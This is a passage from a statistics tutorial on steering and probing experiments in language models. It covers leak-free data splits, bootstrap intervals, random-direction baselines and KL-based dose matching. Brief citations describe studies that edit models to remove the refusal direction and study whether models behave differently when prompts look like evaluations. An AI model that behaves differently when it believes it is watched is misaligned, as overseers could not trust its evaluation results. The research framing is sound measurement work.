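### Checks that stop the run

Adeika and Osuagwu show how to build these checks into an experiment. Their identifiers also contain the data set, the condition and the prompted word, and a single program makes every split. Before training starts, the program stops if a trial appears in more than one set, if the test participant also appears in the training data when the test is meant to use a new person, or if the test contains a class that the training data lack. It also stops if a model that needs validation data has none. For each fold, the program records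 a SHA-256 digest of the sorted identifiers, along with the code version, the seed and a checksum of the input data. The archive holds 1,890 such records.

The assertions catch a split that breaks the rules, and the digest detects a change from one valid split to another. Using the digest alone would be weaker, because a digest can be computed for any split, even one that breaks the rules.

Where the check runs in the program also matters. In an early version of their analysis, Zhang and colleagues stored the split in two lists, one with two entries for each row of the other. Several scripts paired the wrong lists, and Python silently discarded the surplus entries, so every row after the first took its label from the wrong place. A digest of either stored list would have matched, because the lists themselves were correct, but a digest of the identifiers and sets as the analysis used them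 would have exposed the mistake at once. The team found the error because it had programmed the split a second time, independently, and the two versions disagreed. The fix changed the numbers only modestly, but enough to reverse the paper's central conclusion.

### What a matching fingerprint can miss

Changing one letter produces an unrelated digest, so digests can't show that two questions are nearly identical. *Refnd* (2026) reports that after a random split of peptides (short chains of amino acids), many in the test set were almost or completely identical to one in the training set. The paper's software removes most of these cases by keeping similar peptides on the same side of the split, but a few remain because its search for similar peptides is approximate.

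*Actions with Receipts* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, compares identifiers and content digests across its sets and invalidates the test results if it finds any overlap. Its separate check for near-duplicates hashes normalised text, which can catch copies that differ only in formatting but would miss a paraphrase. To find paraphrases, the experimenter has to compare the wording itself, for instance by listing the most similar construction pair for each confirmation question and reading the closest matches.

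*Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) publishes an MD5 digest for every image and keeps each patient's images in one set where possible. One of its data sets consists of frames from 16 videos, with no higher-level grouping available, so the researchers had to split it frame by frame. They say this is why a model trained on that data set alone scores close to the maximum. The digests can all be correct even when neighbouring frames of the same video are on both sides of the split.

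Processing can also leak information between sets that have no items in common. One of Adeika and Osuagwu's data sets stores its 3.1-second trials end to end. A common filter spreads each signal over about 3.3 seconds. Filtering the whole recording would have mixed neighbouring trials from different folds, so they filtered each trial separately. In a probing experiment, scaling the activations with an average over all the data causes a similar but milder leak. The usual remedy is to compute the average from the training items only.

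A fingerprint of the questions also doesn't show that the saved activations belong to them. Zhang and colleagues filed almost all of their activations under the wrong item and layer because they reshaped an array incorrectly. The correct and misfiled versions had absolute differences as large as 370, yet their cosine similarity stayed above 0.99. A team can catch this error by recomputing a few activations and comparing them with the saved ones, as long as it also checks the relative difference.

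A split without leaks can still be too easy if the same person wrote all three sets in the same style. Zolfaghari's probes had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Wording may not fully explain the drop, since four of the five models' probes transferred almost perfectly to a different set of questions. Zolfaghari also lost the original computing environment, and the models in the rewording test may have had different fine-tuning settings. Still, a few reworded questions are easy to add to any confirmation set.

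### Using the confirmation set once

A fingerprint identifies the confirmation questions but doesn't record how often the experimenter looked at results on them. She could try 32 layers on those questions and report the best, and the published fingerprint would still match.

Sion sealed the test data and logged access to it. The main probe had to identify a point on the path that the model didn't choose. Sion compared 136 combinations of layer and probe settings on development data. The best got both members of a pair of related networks right only 3.0% of the time, which is about chance, while a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice scored 15.6%. Sion still kept the chosen probe and the criterion for success, verified the hashes and opened the test set once. The probe scored 2.0% and the baseline 19.5%. Sion describes the seal as a procedural safeguard that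 wouldn't stop an administrator, so readers still have to trust the log.

Few interpretability papers seem to use hashes for their splits. Sion checked that no prompt had the same hash in the development and test data, and Zhang and colleagues used hashes to assign items, but neither studied steering. A brief search found no published steering experiment that recorded a digest of its split, though it could have missed one in an appendix or code repository.

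Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) come closer to the full procedure in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*. They tested whether three models' representations could predict how strongly cells respond when researchers suppress a gene, and they kept all rows for the same target gene in one set. For the larger of their two data sets, with 10,439 rows, they published SHA-256 digests of the labels and the split, then checked both against the digests immediately before and after the final test.

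They had also fixed the criterion for success before testing the first model. A model had to beat a simple baseline by an average of at least 0.02 in $R^2$, the share of variation explained, and by that much in at least four of five training runs. On the larger data set the average gain was 0.029, but only three runs met the threshold, so they didn't claim success. If they had set the rule after seeing the results, they might have been tempted to require only three.

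Shoeibi and Yousefi used the same 1,565 test rows for all three models, so "once" here means once per model. They reused the original rule for the second and third models and decided before each test how they would extract the representations, which left little room to exploit earlier results. But they saved row-by-row predictions only for the first model. Computing confidence intervals for the others would have required reopening the test set, so they reported those models without intervals. The hypothetical experimenter should save the answer and margin for each of the 200 questions, with and without steering, the first time she runs the confirmation set.

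## Putting a bootstrap interval on a steering effect

The experimenter has recorded whether the model answered each of her 200 confirmation questions correctly with and without steering. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points with steering, but another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a different figure. A confidence interval puts a range around the measured effect to allow for this variation. If she repeated the experiment many times with new questions, about 95% of her 95% intervals should contain the true effect. The share that actually do is called the interval's coverage.

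### The bootstrap algorithm

The experimenter can't write thousands of new question sets, so she draws new sets from the questions she already has.

1. For each question, record the change: 1 if steering turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if the result stayed the same.
2. Draw 200 questions at random with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
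3. Compute the average change over the drawn questions. This is one replicate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 replicates.
5. Sort the replicates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

This is the percentile interval, and in the invented example it runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. The standard deviation of the replicates estimates the standard error, which is how much the effect would typically vary from one set of questions to another. For an average, a formula gives nearly the same answer. Steering changed the outcome on 32 of the 200 questions, a share of 0.16, and the average change was 0.06, so

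$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 - 0.06^2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 6 points gives 0.5 to 11.5 again.

The number of replicates is separate from the sample size. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 and points out that this number controls only how precisely the program computes the percentiles. In the invented example, the ends of the interval would typically move by about 0.1 points between two runs with 10,000 replicates, and by a few tenths of a point with 1,000. More replicates would make the ends more stable, but she needs more questions to get a narrower interval.

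Her lower limit is so close to zero that the choice of method matters. An exact sign test uses only the 32 questions whose outcome changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur 5.01% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold that the interval just clears. The evidence is borderline either way, even before she allows for the templates. (An interval above zero would also show only that steering raised accuracy, not that random directions would have done any worse.)

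### Keep both answers to a question together

Whenever the program draws a question, it has to take both the steered and the unsteered answer. If it drew 200 steered answers and, separately, 200 unsteered ones, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

and the interval would run from −3.7 to 15.7 points. This unpaired interval is too wide because it treats the two runs as if they had used different questions. In fact, a question that the model gets right without steering is usually one it gets right with steering as well. The correlation between the two outcomes is 0.68, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the variation in difficulty.

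Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, resampled this way to estimate how much of a steering effect survives fine-tuning. They edited five models' weights to remove or weaken the direction associated with refusing requests, then fine-tuned the edited models. They tested the original, edited and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same 100 harmful prompts. Their main measure is preservation, the share of the original effect that remains after fine-tuning. They resampled the prompts 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's results from the three versions together. For Qwen3-14B after supervised fine-tuning, preservation was 0.15, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.23.

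### Resample whole templates

The calculation so far treats the 200 questions as unrelated, although the four from each template tend to change together. With $m$ questions per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their changes, the variance of the average grows by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, so her 200 questions give only as much precision as 80 unrelated ones. The standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2.5}$ to 4.4 points, and the interval widens to about −2.7 to 14.7, which includes zero.

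She doesn't need to know $\rho$ if she draws whole templates. The program draws 50 templates with replacement and takes all four questions from each, with both answers.

```python
import numpy as np

def template_interval(gain, size, reps=10_000, seed=0):
    # gain: improvements minus losses in each template
    # size: number of questions in each template
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    draws = rng.integers(len(gain), size=(reps, len(gain)))
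    effects = gain[draws].sum(axis=1) / size[draws].sum(axis=1)
    return np.percentile(100 * effects, [2.5, 97.5])
```

Two cases show how this captures the correlation. Suppose first that the 32 changes fall in 32 different templates. Each template then contributes at most one question to the total, and the standard error is 2.7 points, about the same as before. Now suppose that the 22 improvements fall in only 10 templates, with four in one template, three in each of three others, two in each of another three and one in each of the last three. The 10 losses fall in five other templates, with three, three, two, one and one losses. The accuracy is the same, but $\rho$ is now about 0.5. Drawing the template with four improvements twice instead of once, or missing it, moves the total by four questions, and the standard error rises to 4.4 points.

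Correlations within real templates can be even higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that fills school-level word problems with different names and numbers. Scores on two problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from 10.

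These figures are for one model's accuracy, so they can't stand in for $\rho$ in a steering experiment. A template that is hard without steering is usually hard with it too, and pairing removes that shared difficulty. The experimenter needs the correlation between the changes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates $\rho$ this way when comparing models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With about 860 questions per subject, even a $\rho$ of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance.

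The right unit to resample isn't always the individual test instance. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) has 154 test instances built from 24 source tables, and it resamples the tables. But if every version of a test would contain the same mix of subjects, the experimenter shouldn't treat subjects as random draws. Qiu also grouped the problems of another benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when the mix of groups changed from draw to draw, and 99% when Qiu kept the mix fixed.

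Resampling templates gives an interval for questions from new templates. If she only cared about new questions from the same 50 templates, the interval would be about 2 to 10 points, because differences between templates would no longer add uncertainty. Most readers will want to use the vector on wording she didn't write, so she should report the wider interval from resampling templates.

### The bias-corrected and accelerated interval

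The percentile interval works best when the replicates spread evenly around the estimate. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same replicates but reads off different percentiles. Instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, it takes

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper end. The bias term $z_0$ is zero if half of the replicates fall below the original estimate. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness, and the program estimates it by leaving out each question (or each template) in turn and recomputing the effect. If both terms are zero, the formula returns the ordinary percentiles.

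In the invented example, if the questions were independent, both terms would be about 0.006 and BCa would take roughly the 2.7th and 97.7th percentiles, which makes no practical difference. The program still has to split ties when it computes $z_0$. About 7% of the replicates equal exactly 6 points, and counting none of them as below the estimate would wrongly shift the interval down by about 0.4 points.

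Other comparisons also suggest that BCa adds little for accuracy. The job site Indeed reported on its engineering blog that BCa gave no measurable improvement in a simulation of a classifier with 70% accuracy. For Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, BCa raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. BCa can do worse on small sets of yes-or-no scores, where it has to estimate its corrections from very little data. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% percentile intervals contained the true value 62.9% of the time with 15 scores and 88.6% with 100, compared with 55.1% and 85.6% for BCa.

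BCa is more useful for ratios and other skewed statistics. Glass and colleagues also edited models to give shorter answers. For Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, they report a preservation of 1.22 with a percentile interval of 1.11 to 1.42. This interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, so a BCa interval would be worth computing. BCa also works with grouped data. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) keeps all results for one item together when it computes BCa intervals.

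### Other sources of variation

An interval from resampled questions captures only the variation due to the choice of test items. The table lists this source of variation and four others, along with when the experimenter can ignore each one.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | When she can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Resample whole templates | The claim concerns only these questions |
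| Contrast pairs | Resample the pairs, rebuild the vector and run the steered model again | The claim concerns one published vector |
| Sampled generations | Generate several answers to each question, with and without steering | The answers don't vary between runs |
| Training runs | Repeat the training with other random seeds | The claim concerns one set of weights |
| Judge | Compare with a second judge or with human labels | A program can check the answer exactly |

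When the model writes free text with some randomness, it matters how the bootstrap handles repeated runs on the same input. In a simulation with 200 inputs and five runs per input, Indeed compared several ways of doing this. The best method resampled the inputs and kept all five runs of each one together. Its interval had 95.2% coverage and was less than half as wide as the interval from a single run per input. Resampling the runs within each input as well made the interval 31% wider than necessary. Replacing the five runs with their most common answer gave 0% coverage, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer and the interval was around the vote's accuracy instead of the single answer's.

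Extra runs reduce only the variation between runs. If $\rho$ is now the correlation between runs on the same question, $k$ runs multiply the width of the interval by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

A study from Indeed compared step-by-step with direct answers on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. For Gemma 3 12B, the difference was consistent between runs ($\rho = 0.89$), and five runs narrowed the interval by only 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, $\rho$ was 0.02 and the interval narrowed by 54%. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised a difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. An experimenter can estimate $\rho$ from a small pilot before doing more runs.

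Training runs matter if the claim is about a training method. Glass and colleagues repeated one condition five times, fine-tuning the same edited Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with different random states. The refusal rates were 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.011. For comparison, measuring a rate of 0.146 on 100 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.146 \times 0.854}{100}} \approx 0.035$$

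so the choice of prompts contributes about three times as much uncertainty as the training run. Together they come to 0.037, barely more than the prompts alone. Glass and colleagues reasonably conclude that variation between runs is small next to their effects, since the edit reduced the average refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.06.

That conclusion is less secure for small differences. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.033. Fine-tuning also hardly changed the refusal rate in the repeated condition. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average rate to 0.61, and its results might vary more. Testing two fine-tuned models on the same prompts cancels some of the variation between prompts but none of the variation between training runs.

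A language model used as a judge can mislabel answers, and the bootstrap interval doesn't account for those errors because each answer keeps its label in every resample. Glass and colleagues used such a judge to decide whether each answer was a refusal, and compared it with a simple search for phrases such as "I can't". The two methods agreed on 92.4% of 3,000 answers, but the refusal rate was 58.6% according to the judge and 63.1% according to the phrase search. Most of the disagreements were answers that gave a warning and then complied, which the phrase search counted as refusals. The researchers reviewed about a fifth of the disagreements and agreed with the judge every time.

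A scoring error cancels out of a steering effect if it is equally common with and without steering. It won't cancel if the scorer mislabels responses that give a warning and then comply, and steering makes those responses more common. The experimenter should therefore check a sample of labels from both conditions.

### How much the vector depends on the contrast pairs

The steering vector is itself an estimate, since other contrast pairs would have given a slightly different direction. Braun measured this variation on 36 data sets with Llama 2-7B-Chat, using activations from layer 13. For each data set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. In most data sets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, so Braun suggests that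 about 150 pairs are usually enough. Data sets on which steering worked better also tended to need fewer pairs.

Each subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, however, and this overlap raises the similarity. A "subset" of all 500 would have a similarity of exactly 1, however noisy the pairs were. A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters if the pairs are independent. Let $r$ be the variance of one pair's activation difference, summed over all dimensions and divided by the squared length of the true average difference. For a subset of $n$ pairs out of $N$, the expected similarity is about

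$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r/N}{1 + r/n}}$$

If the pairs had no direction in common, $r$ would be infinite, but 150 of the 500 pairs would still give a similarity of $\sqrt{150/500} \approx 0.55$.

A similarity of 0.95 with 150 pairs corresponds to an $r$ of about 24. If the reference came from 500 separate pairs, the expected similarity would be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + r/150)(1 + r/500)}} \approx 0.91$$

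and two teams that each wrote their own 150 pairs would get vectors with a similarity of about 0.86. Braun's advice still seems reasonable for a first experiment, but a second team shouldn't expect a similarity of 0.95 from new pairs.

The similarity also doesn't measure how much the steering effect would change. Braun found, when comparing types of prompt, that vectors pointing in noticeably different directions can steer about equally well. To learn how much the choice of pairs affects the result, the experimenter has to measure the effect again with rebuilt vectors.

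### Resampling the contrast pairs as well

A two-level procedure includes both the contrast pairs and the test questions.

1. Save the activation difference for each of the 400 contrast pairs. In 32-bit format, this takes about 6.6 megabytes for one layer.
2. Draw 400 pairs with replacement and average their differences to get a new vector. If the pairs also come from templates, draw whole templates.
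3. Run the model with the new vector on all 200 confirmation questions, and compare the answers with the saved unsteered ones.
4. Draw 50 confirmation templates with replacement and compute the effect. Do this 50 times, since it requires no further use of the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 200 new vectors, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting 10,000 effects.

Step 3 takes the most compute because it requires 40,000 steered answers. This is manageable when each answer is a single token. If the answers are long, she can start with 20 rebuilt vectors and measure how much their effects vary on the full set of questions. If their standard deviation is 2 points and the test templates contribute a standard error of 4.4 points, the total standard error would be $\sqrt{4.4^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.8$ points, so she would have little reason to do more work on the contrast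 pairs.

Each redrawn set contains only about 253 different pairs, so the rebuilt vectors are noisier than the original. If the noise weakens steering, the replicates will centre below 6 points and the percentile interval will be too low. The experimenter should compare the rebuilt vectors' average effect with the original 6 points. If they differ noticeably, a simple remedy is to centre the interval on 6 points and use the replicates only to estimate the standard error.

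*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards particular languages, re-estimates its steering subspace (a small set of directions) on each resample and measures how closely it agrees with the original. It also resamples the evaluation prompts and combines the two results into a weighted stability score. The score can help compare methods, but it isn't an interval for the steering effect, because it doesn't show how far the effect moves when both the subspace and the prompts change.

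### Small samples and zero events

Many researchers skip the bootstrap and use the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends this interval for language-model evaluations and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Indeed partly agrees but prefers the bootstrap as a single method for many kinds of metric. In its simulation with 200 inputs and five runs each, the two methods had almost identical coverage, 94.7% for the normal approximation and 95.2% for the bootstrap.

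Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage, so bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of small samples.

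These results are easier to reconcile than the recommendations, because Indeed simulated an accuracy of 70%, where right and wrong answers are both common, while Bowyer and colleagues included many accuracies close to 0 or 1. The count of the rarer outcome matters more than the total number of questions. In the invented steering experiment, the relevant counts are 22 improvements and 10 losses, which are enough for a rough interval but not for a precise limit.

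The clearest failure occurs when an event never happens. If a steered model gives no harmful answers in 100 trials, every resample also contains none, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The normal approximation gives the same useless result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. With zero events in $n$ independent trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

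$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

which is 3.7% for 100 trials. If the 100 prompts came from 25 templates whose questions always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 25 independent trials, and the limit would be 13%.

A ratio can have a zero-width interval too. Glass and colleagues report a preservation of 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00. The edited model refused one prompt in 100 both before and after fine-tuning, presumably the same one, so the two rates matched in every resample and the ratio was always 1. The rates could still differ on other prompts, so this interval doesn't show that fine-tuning preserves the effect perfectly.

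Rare events can make a bootstrap unstable even when the sample contains a few of them. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 84 answers for each of 20 items. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025. A bootstrap that divides each replicate by its own standard error gave 0.18, because a few resamples contained almost no variation in harmful compliance, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper reports 0.025 as its main result, noting that 99.5% of the replicates had the same sign. But standard formulas also tend to understate uncertainty when there are few independent items, so calling the result unresolved is safer until someone tests more items.

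### Too few templates

Resampling templates works only if there are enough of them. Qiu measured the coverage of 95% intervals on sets of 100 mathematics problems drawn from fewer and fewer templates.

| Templates × problems | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

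Qiu found the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. When 40 tasks came from two repositories, resampling the repositories gave 53% coverage. When all 40 came from one repository, coverage was 0% because every resample was the same.

Such an experiment can estimate $\rho$ from earlier data. Qiu estimated it on separate pilot results and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage for the concentrated samples back to between 93% and 98%. The hypothetical experimenter has 50 templates, which should be enough for resampling, but she could estimate $\rho$ on the selection set to plan a larger test. If $\rho$ is 0.5, adding new templates is much more efficient than adding questions to the old ones. With one question from each of 200 templates, her standard error would be 2.8 points instead of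 4.4.

### Choosing the layer before resampling

An interval is also misleading if the experimenter chooses the best layer using the confirmation questions and then resamples only that layer's results. In the earlier calculation with 32 useless layers, the best one gained about 12 questions by luck. Its bootstrap interval would run from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, as it would for a real effect of the same size. If the layers were independent, at least one of the 32 would have an interval entirely above zero more than half the time, whereas a single useless layer chosen in advance should have one only about 2.5% of the time.

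Choosing the layer again in every resample doesn't fix this, because the resamples contain the same lucky questions. If she has no separate selection set, she can choose the layer on the templates in each resample and measure the effect on those left out, about 18 of the 50.

With a separate selection set, the template interval is valid for the particular vector, layer and strength she chose. It doesn't cover repeating the whole procedure, which might lead another team to a different layer. To cover that, she would have to resample the selection set too, and choose the layer and strength again for each rebuilt vector. A brief search found no published steering study that does this, probably because it multiplies the computing time by the number of settings. A faster check is to resample the saved selection results and count how often each layer comes out best. If the best layer keeps changing,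 she can also measure the runners-up on the confirmation set, as long as her original choice of layer remains the main result.

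## Comparing a steering vector with random directions

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the steering vector's measured effect would vary with a different sample of questions, but it doesn't show whether other vectors would work as well. If almost any vector of the same size would raise accuracy as much, the experimenter didn't need her 400 contrast pairs. To check this, she replaces the steering vector with vectors of the same size in random directions and counts how many raise accuracy at least as much.

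In the invented example, 3 of 99 random directions raise accuracy by 6 points or more, so matching the steering vector by luck is fairly rare. But she tests all the directions on the same 200 questions, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform on new questions, and the interval from resampling templates may still include zero. With thousands of questions, she could instead get a narrow interval well above zero for an effect that half of all random directions also produce.

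### Drawing and testing the directions

1. Draw 4,096 independent numbers, one for each dimension, from a normal distribution with mean zero.
2. Divide the resulting vector by its length. This makes every direction equally likely. (Numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1 would favour the diagonals.)
3. Scale the vector to the same dose as the steering vector and add it at the same layer and token positions.
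4. Score the same 200 questions and subtract the saved unsteered score.
5. Repeat this for $B$ random directions and count the number, $b$, whose effect is at least as large as the steering vector's.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

which is $(3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$ in the invented example. The test needs 19,800 steered answers, but each is a single token.

Each random direction has to stay the same for all 200 questions, as it does in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). If the program draws a new direction for every question, the pushes largely average out, and the random effects look smaller than they are. Accuracy moves in steps of half a point, so some random directions may tie with the steering vector by gaining exactly 12 questions, and these ties count towards $b$. Comparing whole numbers of questions is safer than comparing percentages, which the computer may round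 differently.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. The cosine similarity between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0141 in Qwen3-14B, close to the 0.0140 that the formula gives for its 5,120-dimensional activations. A small p-value therefore shows only that the steering vector outperforms directions unrelated to it, which is easier than outperforming directions built from the same contrast pairs.

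### Why the formula adds one

If the steering vector were just another random direction, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by effect, so its chance of being in the top four would be 4 in 100. The ones added in the formula count the steering vector itself as part of the ranking. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the same formula for tests that shuffle data labels, and gives the conditions under which it is exact.

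Many researchers use $b/B$ instead, which makes the p-value too small. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why. For example, if 1 of 20 random directions has at least as large an effect as the steering vector, this formula gives $1/20 = 0.05$. But a useless vector would do at least this well, ranking first or second out of 21, 9.5% of the time.

The error is worse when no random direction matches the steering vector's effect, because $b/B$ is then zero and stays zero after any correction for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random shuffles for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

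The p-value also depends on which random directions the program draws. If 3% of all random directions match the 6 points, another team that drew its own 99 directions would get a p-value above 0.05 about 18% of the time. With 999 directions, the p-value would be much more stable.

### The smallest p-value a test can give

Even if no random direction matches the effect, the p-value can't go below $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.01 for 99 directions. This limit rises when the experimenter makes several comparisons, for example by testing several behaviours. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons $k$. Holm's method is less strict with the others but also multiplies the smallest by $k$. Under either, the smallest possible corrected p-value is

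$$\frac{k}{B+1}$$

| Comparisons | Smallest corrected p-value with 99 directions | Directions needed to reach 0.05 | Directions needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 19 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 199 | 999 |
| 32 | 0.32 | 639 | 3,199 |

With ten behaviours and 99 random directions for each, no effect, however large, can reach 0.05. The numbers in the last two columns are minimums, because a single random direction that matches the effect doubles the p-value.

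Luo and colleagues planned three comparisons at a threshold of 0.01. They first drew 100 directions for each, which made the smallest possible corrected p-value $3/101 \approx 0.03$, above the threshold. They then raised the number to 320. None of the 320 ordinary random directions had as large an effect as the steering vector, so the corrected p-value was 0.0093, the lowest that 320 directions allow. The effect sizes are more informative, because they show that the vector raised the score margin by 4.23, while 95% of the random directions raised it by less than 2.35.

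The same limit applies to bootstrap tests that use this formula. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied whether a model's activations reveal what kind of event will come next in a story it is writing. One of their secondary analyses made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each, so no corrected p-value could be below 0.13. They noticed this and warn against reading the lack of significant results as evidence of no difference. They would have needed about 26,000 resamples per comparison for any corrected p-value to reach 0.05.

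### Giving every direction the same dose

The simplest way to match the dose is to give every random vector the same length as the push it replaces, which is the strength $c$ times the length of $v$. Using the same $c$ isn't enough if the random vector and $v$ differ in length. If $v$ has length 5 and $c$ is 2, a random vector of length 1 has to be multiplied by 10. Multiplying it by 2 would make the random push a fifth as long as the real one, which is far too weak for a fair comparison.

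The length of $v$ also varies between data sets. Braun found that the activation differences of individual contrast pairs had similar lengths across data sets, while the lengths of their averages differed widely. When the differences within a data set point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average is short. Steering at strength 2 can therefore change the activations much more for one behaviour than for another.

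Adding vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. In a pilot with Gemma 4 31B, Jung and colleagues steered towards or away from one kind of story event. At the second-highest strength, all 30 stories in each direction were incoherent and contained no recognisable events. With a random vector of the same length, none of the 30 stories was incoherent.

Luo and colleagues therefore match the change in the model's output instead. They use neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour under study, and measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token $y$ probability $p_0(y)$ without steering and $p_\delta(y)$ after adding a vector $\delta$, the divergence is

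$$\text{KL} = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\ln\frac{p_0(y)}{p_\delta(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.

For a small push, the divergence has a simple approximation. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\ln p(y)$ with respect to the activation, which gives the effect of a tiny push on that token's log-probability, and let $H_y$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

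$$\ln p_\delta(y) \approx \ln p_0(y) + \delta^\top g_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_y\,\delta$$

Averaging over tokens with weights $p_0(y)$ removes the middle term. The probabilities always add up to 1, so any push that raises some of them must lower others by the same total, and the weighted average of $g_y$ is zero. For the same reason, the average of $-H_y$ equals the average of $g_y g_y^\top$. That average is the Fisher information $F$, a matrix that shows how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction. With $\delta = cv$, this leaves

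$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where $\kappa$ is the KL divergence averaged over the neutral prompts, and $F$ is averaged over them as well.

Suppose two vectors of length 1 have $v^\top F v$ values of 0.05 and 0.0125. At strength 2, their $\kappa$ values are 0.1 and 0.025. Because $\kappa$ grows with the square of the strength, the second vector needs strength 4 to reach a $\kappa$ of 0.1.

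The behaviour score $s$ changes by about $c\,(\nabla s \cdot v)$, where $\nabla s$ is its gradient. Solving the previous formula for $c$, substituting and dividing by $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ gives

$$\frac{\Delta s}{\sqrt{2\kappa}} \approx \frac{\nabla s \cdot v}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

If all directions have the same $\kappa$, they differ only in the right-hand side, which is the behaviour change a direction achieves for a given amount of general disturbance. If they only have the same length, $v^\top F v$ can still vary, so a random direction can fail just because the model hardly responds to it.

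| | Equal length | Equal output change |
|---|---|---|
| What is the same for every direction | Distance the activation moves | Average KL divergence on neutral prompts |
| What can still differ | How much the output changes | Distance the activation moves; output change on other prompts |
| Extra work | None | A search for each direction's strength |

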